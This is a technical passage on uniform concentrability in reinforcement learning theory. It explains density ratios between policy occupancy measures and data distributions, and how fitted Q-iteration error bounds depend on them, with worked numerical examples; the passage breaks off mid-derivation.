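# Uniform concentrability: assuming that the data cover every policy in reinforcement learning

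## What it means for data to cover every policy

Uniform concentrability is an assumption in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning sequences of decisions from rewards. A learner's data, such as doctors' past prescriptions or a robot's earlier trials, come from particular policies, or ways of behaving. From these data, the learner has to predict how well other policies would do, including some that nobody has tried. Uniform concentrability requires a single number C such that no policy reaches any situation and takes any given action there more than C times as often as that combination occurs in the data. The learner's average error under whatever policy it chooses is then at most its average error on the data multiplied by a factor that depends on C.

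### Decisions, values and the Bellman operator

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of the next state, P(·|s,a), depend only on the current state and action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the state could describe a patient's condition and the action the choice of medication. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions that gives a probability distribution over the actions for each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.

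Most of the theory exists in two versions, discounted and finite-horizon. In the discounted setting, the process runs forever, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If each reward is at most 1, the total is at most 1/(1−γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. In the finite-horizon setting, an episode ends after H steps, rewards add up without discounting, and the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. H plays the same role here as 1/(1−γ) does in the discounted setting.

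The value function V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s under policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward from s when the first action is a and π chooses all the later ones. Some deterministic policy π* is at least as good as every other policy from every state, and its Q-function is Q*. The greedy policy of Q*, which takes the action with the highest Q*-value in each state, is optimal. Much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating Q* and then acting greedily on the estimate.

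The Bellman operator T makes the estimation possible. It takes any function f of states and actions and returns another:

(Tf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[max over a′ of f(s′,a′)], where s′ follows P(·|s,a).

T adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action according to f. Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged. T is also a contraction, meaning that if two functions differ by at most δ everywhere, their images under T differ by at most γδ. Applying T repeatedly to any starting function therefore leads to Q*, with an error after k rounds of at most γ^k times the initial error. In the finite-horizon setting, no limit is needed, because one can start from zero after the last step and work backwards, applying T once per step.

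### Learning from transitions, with a restricted class of functions

All this assumes that P is known, but a learner usually has only transitions, records of the form (s, a, r, s′). In offline learning, somebody else collected the transitions, and the learner cannot add to them. Theorists commonly assume that the pairs (s, a) are independent draws from one probability distribution, the data distribution μ. In adaptive or online learning, the learner gathers its own transitions, so the distribution shifts as its policy changes. The usual performance measure in this setting is regret, the total shortfall in reward against an optimal policy over all rounds. In *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026) condition the distribution of each new pair on everything that came before, and use the average of these distributions over a batch in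 place of μ.

Counting transitions separately for each state works only when there are few states. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls a lower bound for problems with A actions, X states, H steps and no further structure. Finding the best of a large set of policies can require a number of samples proportional to the smaller of A^H and X·A. With ten actions and twenty steps, A^H is already 10^20, and X·A is no better if the states are camera images.

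The usual solution is function approximation. The learner searches for a good function within a fixed class F, such as all the functions that a certain neural network can represent. Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) is the basic algorithm for this. It starts from some f₀ in F, computes the target r + γ · max over a′ of f₀(s′,a′) for each recorded transition, and fits a new function f₁ in F to these targets by least squares. It then repeats the process with f₁ in place of f₀, and so on. The average target given s and a is (Tf₀)(s,a), so each round is an ordinary regression whose correct answer is Tf₀. The difference f₁ − Tf₀ is the Bellman residual of the round.

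FQI needs more from F than realizability, the assumption that Q* belongs to F. An assumption of this kind would be enough for ordinary regression, but the function to be learned in each round of FQI is Tf for the current f, and Tf may lie outside F even when Q* is in F. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that Tf belong to F for every f in F. When completeness holds only approximately, theorists measure the violation by the inherent Bellman error, which is the largest mean squared distance, under μ, from Tf to the nearest member of F, over all f in F. More data cannot reduce the regression error below this level.

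Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, observe that completeness implies realizability for a finite class. Applying T repeatedly to a function in the class gives functions that are also in the class and are increasingly close to Q*. Since there are only finitely many possible distances between functions in the class and Q*, the distance must eventually reach zero.

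Completeness is nonetheless an awkward assumption. Enlarging the function class can only help realizability, but Chen and Jiang point out, as does Li, that adding a single function may destroy completeness. The class containing only Q* is complete because TQ* = Q*. If we add another function f, the new class is complete only if Tf equals f or Q*. Tf cannot equal f, because Q* is the only fixed point of T, and it would equal Q* only by coincidence.

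### Occupancy and the density ratio

Completeness concerns the functions. Coverage concerns the data, and to state it one needs a description of where a policy goes. Fix a distribution over starting states. The occupancy measure of π at step t, written d_t^π, gives each pair (s,a) the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at exactly that step. The discounted occupancy measure averages over time:

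d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σ γ^t · d_t^π(s,a), with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1−γ makes the total probability 1. In what follows d^π stands for either of these unless the difference matters.

The least one can ask of the data is that they not miss anything the policy does. Formally, d^π is absolutely continuous with respect to μ, written d^π ≪ μ, if every set of state-action pairs with probability zero under μ also has probability zero under d^π. When there are finitely many pairs, this just means that μ(s,a) > 0 wherever d^π(s,a) > 0. Under absolute continuity the density ratio exists:

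w(s,a) = d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a).

A ratio of 3 at a state-action pair means the policy visits that pair three times as often as it appears in the data. On continuous spaces, single points usually have probability zero, so the ratio is undefined and the Radon–Nikodym derivative dd^π/dμ replaces it. This derivative is the function w whose integral over any set E with respect to μ equals d^π(E).

The uniform concentrability coefficient C is the largest value of the density ratio over all policies, all time steps and all state-action pairs:

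C = sup over π, t, s, a of d_t^π(s,a) / μ(s,a).

In the finite-horizon setting, each step often has its own data distribution μ_t in the denominator. Chen and Jiang take the supremum over every policy, including those that randomize or change their rule from step to step. Li restricts it to a given class of policies, which can make C smaller. According to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), most coverage assumptions in the earlier offline literature involve a supremum over all policies and all state-action pairs. C is never less than 1, since two probability distributions have the same total and one cannot be smaller than the other everywhere.

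The bound w ≤ C is equivalent to the inequality d^π(E) ≤ C·μ(E) for every measurable set E, or d^π ≤ Cμ for short, which avoids the quotient. Haußmann and colleagues use the two forms interchangeably. If w ≤ C, integrating w over E gives d^π(E) ≤ C·μ(E). Conversely, if the inequality holds for all sets, then any set with probability zero under μ also has probability zero under d^π, so w exists. The set where w exceeds C must then have probability zero under μ, because otherwise d^π would give that set more than C times its probability under μ.

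If d^π ≤ Cμ, then μ − d^π/C is nowhere negative. So for C > 1, the data distribution μ is a mixture in which a transition comes from the policy's own occupancy measure d^π with probability 1/C and from some other distribution with probability 1 − 1/C. A data set of n transitions therefore contains, on average, n/C that are distributed as if they came from running π. Under uniform concentrability, this is true of every policy at once, although nobody can tell which transitions belong to which policy's share.

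Uniform concentrability requires the bound for every policy because the learner does not know in advance which one it will need. Jamieson notes in *Fitted Q-Iteration* that the algorithm's error analysis uses the occupancy measures of both π* and the greedy policy that the algorithm returns. The greedy policy depends on the data, but a bound over all policies includes it whatever it turns out to be. Later work requires the bound for only one comparison policy (single-policy concentrability), or considers how small C could be under the best possible data distribution (coverability).

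Whether the ratio refers to single steps or to the discounted average can matter a great deal. A bound at every step implies the same bound for the average, but the reverse fails. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) illustrates this with a long chain of states that has only one action and therefore only one policy. The data distribution is that policy's own discounted occupancy measure, so the discounted ratio is 1 everywhere. At step t, however, the policy is in the t-th state with certainty, while the data give that state probability (1−γ)γ^t. With γ = 0.9, the single-step ratio is 10 at the start and about 82 after twenty steps.

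### Why overlap is not enough

Absolute continuity either holds or fails, and it can hold even when the data contain very little of what the policy visits. If a policy spends 60% of its time at a pair that makes up one millionth of the data, the data still cover that pair, but the density ratio there is 600,000. With finitely many pairs, absolute continuity at least guarantees that the ratio is bounded, but with infinitely many it does not. For example, if the policy visits pair k with probability 2^(−k) and the data contain it with probability 3·4^(−k), for k = 1, 2, 3, …, then both probabilities are positive for every pair, but the ratio is 2^k/3, which grows without limit.

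Even in results that assume only overlap, the amount of data needed still depends on a bound on the density ratio. In *Near-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Double Variance Reduction*, Yin, Bai and Wang (2021) require only that the data have positive probability at every state-action pair that some optimal policy can reach. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step, their algorithm needs on the order of H²/(d_m·ε²) episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the optimal value. Here d_m is the smallest positive probability that any pair has in the data at any step. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order. Since no probability exceeds 1, 1/d_m is an upper bound on every density ratio at the pairs that the data contain.

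Continuous actions cause a more drastic failure. Suppose the data choose a steering angle uniformly between −1 and 1, and a deterministic policy always steers at exactly 0.5. The set of pairs with angle 0.5 has probability one under the policy and zero under the data, so no density ratio exists, and by convention C is infinite. Data with angles arbitrarily close to 0.5 do not help, because absolute continuity does not depend on how close the actions are. Haußmann and colleagues show that this happens for every deterministic policy when the exploration has no atoms, meaning no single action has positive probability, as with Gaussian noise around a preferred action. Greedy policies are deterministic, so the assumption in its plain form is suited to problems with finitely many actions.

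### Carrying an error bound from the data to a policy

Regression controls the average squared error under μ, but the quality of a policy depends on errors under its own occupancy measure. Relating the two requires a change of measure, which is the only step where most proofs use C.

Let g be any function of states and actions; in applications it is a Bellman residual. Write E_μ for averages under the data distribution and E_d for averages under d^π, and suppose that d^π ≤ Cμ. Since g² is never negative, replacing each weight d^π(s,a) by the larger weight C·μ(s,a) can only increase the sum:

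E_d[g²] = Σ d^π(s,a)·g(s,a)² ≤ Σ C·μ(s,a)·g(s,a)² = C · E_μ[g²].

On continuous spaces an integral replaces the sum and the argument is the same. For the average absolute error, note that the mean of |g| is never more than its root-mean-square, a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Hence

E_d[|g|] ≤ √(E_d[g²]) ≤ √C · √(E_μ[g²]).

Jamieson uses this chain, whose right-hand side is √C times the error that regression controls. The argument assumes nothing about g, so it holds for any g, but an argument that used more information about the shape of the learner's errors might improve on C.

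If g can be any function, the constant in the first inequality cannot be smaller, because the inequality becomes an equality when all the error is on the pair with the largest ratio. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly notes that a coefficient tailored to a function class's Bellman residuals is no smaller than the largest density ratio if, for each pair, some function in the class has a nonzero residual only at that pair.

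The absolute error allows a finer bound. Rewrite the average under the policy as a weighted average under the data, and apply Cauchy–Schwarz to the product of w and |g|:

E_d[|g|] = E_μ[w·|g|] ≤ √(E_μ[w²]) · √(E_μ[g²]).

The mean square of the density ratio has taken the place of its maximum. Xie and Jiang base their guarantees on this quantity, maximized over the policies that the learner might return. It is never larger than C, because w² ≤ C·w and the average of w under μ is 1. It is also a familiar statistical distance in disguise. The chi-squared divergence between d^π and μ is the average of (w−1)² under μ, and multiplying out the square gives

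E_μ[w²] = 1 + χ²(d^π ‖ μ).

The mean square of the ratio w can be small even when its maximum is infinite. Let μ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and let d^π have density ¾·x^(−1/4). Then w is unbounded near zero, but its mean square is 9/8. However, the chi-squared version bounds only the average absolute error and gives no comparable bound on E_d[g²]. It still requires absolute continuity, without which w does not exist.

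### An example with four state-action pairs

Suppose there are four state-action pairs, with data distribution μ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and a policy with occupancy measure d^π = (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6). The policy spends most of its time on the fourth pair, which has the least data.

| Pair | μ | d^π | Density ratio w | Contribution to E_μ[w²] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
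| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 |

The largest ratio for this policy is 6, so C is at least 6, and other policies could make it larger. The data distribution μ is a mixture of d^π, with weight 1/6, and the distribution (0.46, 0.34, 0.20, 0), with weight 5/6. The second distribution gives the fourth pair zero probability, so every appearance of that pair in the data comes from the d^π part of the mixture.

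Suppose a fitted function has a mean squared error of 0.01 on the data. Its mean squared error under the policy is then at most 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, and the exact value depends on how the error is spread across the pairs. If the function is off by 0.1 at every pair, the mean squared error under the policy is also 0.01. If all the error is at the first pair, it is 0.0025. If all the error is at the fourth pair, the squared error there must be 0.1 to average 0.01 over the data, so the mean squared error under the policy is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which equals the bound.

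For the average absolute error, the bound with √6 gives about 0.245. The last column of the table adds up to about 3.86, so the chi-squared version gives √3.86 × 0.1, or about 0.196. The average absolute error equals this second bound when the error is proportional to the density ratio.

If the fourth pair's share of the data falls to 0.001 and the third pair's share grows by the difference, the supports still overlap, but the ratio at the fourth pair rises to 600. The same mean squared error of 0.01 on the data is then compatible with one of 6 under the policy. The chi-squared factor rises to about 360.

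Finally, suppose the last data probability is zero, so that μ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0), and a function has zero error on the first three pairs and error M on the fourth. Its mean squared error on the data is zero, however large M is. Under the policy, its mean squared error is 0.6·M² and its average absolute error is 0.6·M. No finite C makes 0.6·M² at most C × 0, and taking square roots does not help. The chi-squared version also fails, because its last term is now 0.36 divided by zero. More transitions from the same source would not help, because none of them would contain the fourth pair. If the functions take values between 0 and V_max, the error on the fourth pair cannot exceed V_max, but that limit holds without any data.

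## Adding up the errors of repeated regression, 2003 to 2014

The change-of-measure inequality bounds a fitted function's error under one policy's distribution using its error under the data distribution. Fitted Q-iteration introduces a new regression error in every round and computes each round's targets from the previous round's inaccurate function. A guarantee for its final policy must therefore account for how these errors combine.

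Theorists already had such an account for worst-case errors. If every fitted function is within ε of its Bellman target at every state, then after enough rounds the value of the greedy policy falls short of the optimal value by at most about 2γε/(1−γ)², whatever the starting state. But regression makes the average squared error over the data small, and the errors at a few states can still be large. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, saw this as a serious practical limit of the older results and derived bounds from average squared errors instead. These first bounds were for approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to the greedy policy of the estimate. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, did the same for approximate value iteration, which includes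 FQI.

Using the old bound requires converting the average error into a worst-case error, and this conversion becomes looser as the number of states grows. With N equally weighted states, the worst-case error is at most √N times the root-mean-square error. That factor is 1,000 for a million states, and no such factor exists for continuous states.

Munos, in the tutorial notes *Finite-Time Bounds for Sampling-Based Fitted Dynamic Programming*, traces the difficulty to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The Bellman operator T is a contraction in the worst-case distance, while a least-squares fit behaves well in the average squared distance. Each round of fitted iteration applies both, and the combination need not be a contraction in either distance, so the iteration can diverge. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, recall two counterexamples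 from the mid-1990s with finitely many states, exact Bellman targets and a linear function class that contains the optimal value function. The fitted functions still grow without limit because the inherent Bellman error of the class is infinite.

### The algorithms step by step

FQI runs for K rounds, numbered k = 0, …, K−1. In round k it fits f_{k+1} by least squares to targets built from f_k, and after the last round it returns π_K, the greedy policy of f_K. The Bellman residual of round k, with its sign reversed, is ε_k = Tf_k − f_{k+1}.

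If the algorithm uses the same transitions in every round, f_k depends on the data that round k uses for its regression. *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (Antos, Munos and Szepesvári, 2007) illustrates the problem with a target function that switches between +1 and −1 at a random frequency that always exceeds the sample size. No regression method can recover this function, however large the sample. The analysis therefore has to limit the complexity of all the targets that could arise, which Munos and Szepesvári do by bounding the complexity of the class of differences f − Tg, with f and g in F.

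Fitted value iteration works with functions of the state alone. In each round it draws N states from the data distribution. For each state and action, it draws M next states and averages the resulting targets. It then fits the largest of these averages over the actions at each state. This requires a generative model, a simulator that the learner can start in any state with any action. Taking the largest of several noisy averages also biases the value upward, though the bias shrinks as M grows. FQI has no such bias because it takes the maximum separately at each recorded next state, so a single transition gives an unbiased target.

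### From the residuals to the loss of the final policy

The following derivation is for FQI. Munos (2007) carries it out for fitted value iteration and notes that the version for Q-functions is analogous.

For a policy π, let P^π be the operator that averages a function over the next state-action pair: (P^π g)(s,a) = E[g(s′, π(s′))]. Unlike T, P^π contains no maximum, so it is linear. An inequality between functions means that it holds at every pair (s,a).

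The first step compares f_{k+1} with Q*. Since T uses the best next action according to f_k, and π* may choose another, Tf_k ≥ r + γP^{π*}f_k. Subtracting this from Q* = r + γP^{π*}Q* gives

Q* − f_{k+1} = Q* − Tf_k + ε_k ≤ γP^{π*}(Q* − f_k) + ε_k.

For a lower bound, let π_k be the greedy policy of f_k. Then Tf_k = r + γP^{π_k}f_k, while Q* ≥ r + γP^{π_k}Q*, and so

Q* − f_{k+1} ≥ γP^{π_k}(Q* − f_k) + ε_k.

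Both bounds are linear in the earlier error, so we can apply them K times in a row:

Q* − f_K ≤ Σ γ^{K−1−k} (P^{π*})^{K−1−k} ε_k + γ^K (P^{π*})^K (Q* − f₀), with the sum over k = 0, …, K−1.

The lower bound has the same form, but the product P^{π_{K−1}} ⋯ P^{π_{k+1}} replaces the power of P^{π*} in front of ε_k, and a similar product appears in front of Q* − f₀.

Next comes the loss of the greedy policy π_K. Because π_K is greedy for f_K, P^{π*}f_K ≤ P^{π_K}f_K. Adding and subtracting f_K and Q* then gives

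Q* − Q^{π_K} ≤ γP^{π*}(Q* − f_K) − γP^{π_K}(Q* − f_K) + γP^{π_K}(Q* − Q^{π_K}).

The last term is the loss itself, one step later. Substituting the inequality into itself again and again turns it into a sum over j = 0, 1, 2, … with factors γ^j (P^{π_K})^j. We now insert the upper bound on Q* − f_K in the positive term and the lower bound in the negative term, and take absolute values:

Q* − Q^{π_K} ≤ Σ_j Σ_k γ^{j+K−k} (P^{π_K})^j [(P^{π*})^{K−k} + P^{π_K}P^{π_{K−1}} ⋯ P^{π_{k+1}}] |ε_k| + 2γ^{K+1}V_max/(1−γ).

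The final term accounts for the starting function, assuming that all values lie between 0 and V_max.

Each product of operators in the double sum averages |ε_k| over the pairs that the system can reach after m = j + K − k transitions. In one of the two products, the system follows the final policy for some steps and then the greedy policies of earlier and earlier rounds. No one would use this sequence in practice, but its occupancy measure appears in the proof, so the supremum in C has to include policies that change from step to step.

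Now draw the first pair from a distribution ρ and average both sides. By the change-of-measure inequality, the average of |ε_k| after m transitions is at most √C times the root-mean-square residual on the data. If this residual is at most ε in every round, what remains is a geometric series:

average loss ≤ 2√C · ε · Σ_k γ^{K−k} · Σ_j γ^j + 2γ^{K+1}V_max/(1−γ)

≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · √C · ε + 2γ^{K+1}V_max/(1−γ).

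The sum over k contributes one factor of 1/(1−γ), because errors from all the earlier rounds carry over into f_K. The sum over j contributes the other, because π_K can choose a wrong action at every step of its run. The factor of 2 appears because the estimates can be too low for the optimal policy and too high for the learned one. The change of measure contributes √C only once, however many rounds there are, because the proof applies it directly to each residual after all the operators have acted on it. Applying it again after each round would have multiplied the coefficients.

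In this bound, the first action comes from ρ. If π_K chooses the first action as well as the later ones, every error is one transition closer to the start, and the constant rises from 2γ/(1−γ)² to 2/(1−γ)². For fitted value iteration, Munos obtains 2γ/(1−γ)² for the loss in value itself.

Every application of T shrinks the errors from earlier rounds, so the residual of round k has weight γ^{K−k}. With γ = 0.9, an error in the last round counts about eight times as much as the same error twenty rounds earlier, and the last ten rounds account for about 65% of the total weight when there are many rounds. A learner with a fixed number of simulations could therefore use few of them in the early rounds and most of them near the end.

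### What the bound gives in numbers

If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 10. Suppose C = 10 and every regression has a root-mean-square residual of 0.01, a thousandth of that range. The constant 2γ/(1−γ)² is 180 and √10 × 0.01 is about 0.032, so the bound on the loss is about 5.7, more than half of the largest possible value. With C = 1 the bound would still be 1.8, so most of the amplification comes from the horizon.

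The starting function adds 200 × 0.9^{K+1}, which falls below 0.1 after 72 rounds. If the last regression had a residual of 0.01 and all the others were exact, the bound would be about 0.57. If the same residual occurred only in the regression twenty rounds earlier, the bound would be about 0.07.

To guarantee a loss of at most 0.5 from the regression errors, the residual must be about 11 times smaller. If the residual is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, this takes about 130 times as much data. With γ = 0.99 and the same C and residual, the bound is about 626 on a value scale of 100, which is too large to guarantee anything.

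The bound is a worst case over problems and over patterns of error. Munos and Szepesvári describe the constant 2γ/(1−γ)² as unimprovable for worst-case errors, but the iteration sometimes behaves better. Munos (2007) shows that if the fitted functions converge to a fixed function f, the loss can be bounded using the residual Tf − f, with the smaller constant 2/(1−γ). In the example this constant is 20 instead of 180, and with a coefficient of 10 the bound drops to about 0.63. However, the assumptions do not guarantee convergence.

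### A separate coefficient for each number of steps

Replacing every density ratio with the single number C is wasteful, since the terms with many transitions carry little weight. Munos and Szepesvári define a coefficient for each number of transitions m:

c(m) = sup over π₁, …, π_m of the largest density ratio between ρP^{π₁}P^{π₂} ⋯ P^{π_m} and μ.

The numerator contains the distribution of the system's state after m transitions from ρ, with a possibly different policy at each step. They define it for distributions over states, but the definition for state-action pairs is the same.

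In the double sum above, at most m combinations of j and k lead to the same number of transitions m. The total weight of the terms with m transitions is therefore at most 2mγ^m, which explains the form of their discounted-average concentrability coefficient:

C_{ρ,μ} = (1−γ)² · Σ mγ^{m−1} c(m), with the sum over m = 1, 2, 3, …

The weights (1−γ)²mγ^{m−1} add up to 1, so C_{ρ,μ} is a weighted average of the c(m). Because the square root is concave, the weighted average of √c(m) is at most √C_{ρ,μ}, so the loss bound holds with √C_{ρ,μ} in place of √C. For γ = 0.9, the weights are largest at nine and ten transitions, and the weighted mean number of transitions is 19.

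Munos and Szepesvári also consider a stronger condition, which Munos had introduced in 2003 for finite problems. It requires a constant C_μ such that P(·|s,a) ≤ C_μ·μ for every state and action, where μ is a distribution over states. No single transition can then concentrate the system on a set of states more than C_μ times as much as the data do. Whatever happened earlier, the last transition obeys this limit, so c(m) ≤ C_μ for every m. Taking the supremum over all time steps lies between the two conditions:

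C_{ρ,μ} ≤ sup over m of c(m) ≤ C_μ.

For state-action pairs, the last inequality needs an extra factor because the data must also contain every action often enough. Under the stronger condition, the loss bound holds from every starting state, not just on average over ρ.

The differences can be very large. In an example from Munos (2007), N states form a chain, and the actions "left" and "right" succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the state unchanged. The two end states are absorbing. Let ρ and μ both be uniform. An end state leads back to itself with certainty but has probability 1/N under μ, so C_μ = N. A policy that always goes left eventually gathers nearly all the probability at the left end, so the supremum over time steps is also N. But after m steps, the left end has at most 1 + 0.9m times its initial probability, so c(m) ≤ 1 + 0.9m. For γ = 0.9, the weighted average is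 therefore at most 18.1 for any N.

Munos fits linear functions of the position to this problem. The best fit in the worst-case distance always has an error of ½, while the least-squares fit has a root-mean-square error of about √(2/N). With a million states and γ = 0.9, the older bound on the loss is 90, on a value scale of 10. The new bound is about 255 with C_μ and about 1.1 with C_{ρ,μ}. In this problem, replacing the worst-case error with an average error tightens the bound only when combined with the discounted-average coefficient, C_{ρ,μ}.

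The discounted average can be finite even if c(m) grows without bound. Suppose c(m) = 1.05^m and γ = 0.9. The supremum over time steps is infinite, but C_{ρ,μ} is about 3.5. If c(m) grows by 10% per step, C_{ρ,μ} is 110, and once the growth factor reaches 1/γ, or about 11% growth per step, it is infinite. Munos and Szepesvári relate the growth rate to the top Lyapunov exponent, a quantity from dynamical systems theory that is positive when a system is sensitive to its initial conditions. They define it as the limit superior of log c(m)/m when the policies are chosen to make c(m) as large as possible, and C_{ρ,μ} is finite whenever this exponent is smaller than log(1/γ). They therefore interpret a finite C_{ρ,μ} as a weak stability condition.

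Randomness in the transitions also keeps the coefficients small. Szepesvári and Munos (2005), in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, point out that purely deterministic problems violate the one-step condition but may satisfy the condition on future states. They satisfy the latter, for example, when every policy permutes a finite set of N states. If ρ and μ are uniform, the distribution stays uniform and c(m) = 1, although C_μ = N. The coefficient is also 1 if every action leads to a uniformly random next state, but then actions have no influence on the future, and it is optimal to take the action with the highest immediate reward. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, call the condition a "controllability (or rather uncontrollability)" assumption. It is easier to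 satisfy in systems that no policy can steer very precisely, although controllers are often meant to steer precisely.

### How many samples the theorem needs

The derivation takes the size of the residuals as given. Munos and Szepesvári combine it with results from regression theory to obtain a guarantee for a finite number of samples. Their setting has continuous states in a bounded region, finitely many actions and a generative model. For least-squares fitting, the theorem guarantees that with probability at least 1−δ,

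‖V* − V^{π_K}‖_ρ ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · √C_{ρ,μ} · d_F + η,

where ‖·‖_ρ is the root mean square under ρ and d_F is the square root of the inherent Bellman error. The learner can make η as small as it likes with enough rounds and enough samples, whose numbers are polynomial in 1/η. To remove the term with d_F, the authors let the function class grow with the sample size, and they prove that the loss then tends to zero if rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state.

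A larger coefficient also requires more samples. To keep the loss from sampling below η, the sampling error in each round must be smaller than η by a factor proportional to √C_{ρ,μ}. In the bound for a single round, ignoring logarithms, the number of sampled states N is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the allowed error, and the number of next states M to its square. N is therefore proportional to C_{ρ,μ}² and M to C_{ρ,μ}. The number of samples per round is proportional to NM, so doubling the coefficient multiplies it by eight.

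With n samples in total, the sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/6), compared with n^(−1/4) for ordinary regression under a similar proof technique. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many samples, compared with 16 times for ordinary regression. Munos and Szepesvári attribute the difference to the biased maximum in fitted value iteration and expect that working with Q-functions would remove it.

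A problem with a finite coefficient can still be hard. Munos and Szepesvári cite a 1989 lower bound by Chow and Tsitsiklis for problems on a d-dimensional cube with smooth rewards and smooth, uniformly bounded transition densities. These problems satisfy even the one-step condition with a common constant, but any algorithm that guarantees an error of at most ε in the optimal value function needs on the order of 1/ε^d queries for some of them. Coverage limits how much regression errors can grow by the final policy, but it does not make the regressions themselves easy.

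### Experiments with a replacement problem

Munos (2007) tests his theory on the problem of when to replace a product such as a car, as do Munos and Szepesvári. The state is the product's accumulated use, between 0 and 10. At each step the owner either keeps the product and pays maintenance costs that rise with use, or pays to replace it. Use increases by an exponentially distributed amount, so the one-step coefficient is easy to compute.

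Munos adds a jump to the cost function, uses γ = 0.6 and fits sums of cosines by least squares. The coefficient C_μ is about 6. The table compares the error terms that enter the older bound and two versions of the new one. All three terms must be multiplied by 2γ/(1−γ)² = 7.5 to give the bounds.

| Sample points and basis functions | Worst-case error | C_μ × mean absolute error | √C_μ × root-mean-square error |
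|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points, 20 functions | 12.4 | 0.367 | 1.16 |
| 2,000 points, 40 functions | 12.4 | 0.0552 | 0.897 |

A continuous function cannot match a jump, so its worst-case error is at least half the height of the jump. The older bound therefore stays at 93 however much data there is. Both average errors fall as the data and the number of basis functions increase. The mean absolute error falls much faster, because squaring gives more weight to the few points near the jump.

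Munos and Szepesvári run experiments with a simulator, a smooth cost and polynomials as the function class, on a problem where C_μ = 5. As the degree of the polynomials rises, the error of the fitted value function first falls, because the class can represent the function better, and then rises through overfitting, which more samples reduce. They also compare drawing new samples in each round with reusing one sample of the same total size in every round. Over 50 runs, reuse lowers the variance considerably and hardly increases the bias, which agrees with their theory. The experiments support the account of approximation and sampling errors, but they do not test how the loss depends on concentrability, because the coefficient is the same throughout. Munos and Szepesvári plotted the error of the value function rather than the loss of the greedy policy because that loss fell so quickly.

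### One trajectory instead of a simulator

Many applications have no simulator, only a record of a system running under an existing controller. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008) prove a guarantee for a single trajectory of one fixed policy, with continuous states and finitely many actions. Successive states are now dependent, so a long record could contain little information if the system hardly moved. They therefore assume exponential β-mixing, which means that knowing the trajectory so far changes the probabilities of events m or more steps ahead by an amount that decreases exponentially in a power of m. The proof cuts the trajectory into blocks and treats alternate blocks as almost independent of each other. They also assume that the states follow a stationary distribution and that the policy takes each action in every state with at least some minimum positive probability.

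Their algorithm is a form of policy iteration, but the errors propagate in the same way, and the bound again has the factors 2γ/(1−γ)² and √C_{ρ,μ}. The sampling error shrinks as N^(−1/4) for a trajectory of length N, up to logarithmic factors and the effect of mixing. If the mixing is only polynomial, the bound shrinks only logarithmically in N. The analysis needs both mixing, which makes the trajectory informative about the distribution μ that the existing policy generates, and concentrability, which relates μ to the distributions of other policies.

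The 2007 paper by the same three authors analyzes FQI on a single trajectory, with continuous actions. Its density ratios compare only distributions over states, so they can be finite even when the learned policy is deterministic. For the actions, Antos and colleagues assume that rewards, transition probabilities and fitted functions change at a limited rate as the action changes, so that an error at one action implies errors at nearby actions that the data contain. The sampling error then shrinks more slowly, roughly as N^(−1/(4(d_A+1))) with d_A action dimensions, so halving it takes 256 times as much data even with a single action dimension.

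### Smaller coefficients

*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) replaces the largest density ratio in the loss bound with the mean square of the ratio, as in the chi-squared version of the change of measure. This tightens the bound considerably if the only state-action pairs underrepresented in the data are ones that policies seldom visit. Suppose that after m transitions a policy is at a certain pair with probability 0.001, the data contain this pair with probability 0.00001, and the ratio is constant elsewhere. The largest ratio is 100, so under the older bound the residual can grow by a factor of 10. The mean square is only about 1.1, which limits the growth to a factor of about 1.05.

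The supremum over policies remains because the proof involves the greedy policies from every round. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, removes most of these policies from the proof by changing the policy slowly. As Munos and Szepesvári describe it, the algorithm estimates advantages under the current policy π. The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the gain from taking action a once and then returning to π. The algorithm searches for a policy with a large average advantage and mixes it into the current one with a small weight, so that performance does not suddenly drop.

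A short calculation shows why the optimal policy is then the only one that the starting states need to cover. Let ν be the distribution of states from which the learner can start new runs, and let d_ν^π be the discounted occupancy measure of π over states when it starts from ν. Suppose the algorithm stops when the best available advantage, averaged over d_ν^π, is at most ε. The loss of π equals the average of A^π over the discounted occupancy measure of π*, divided by 1−γ. Changing the measure from π* to π gives

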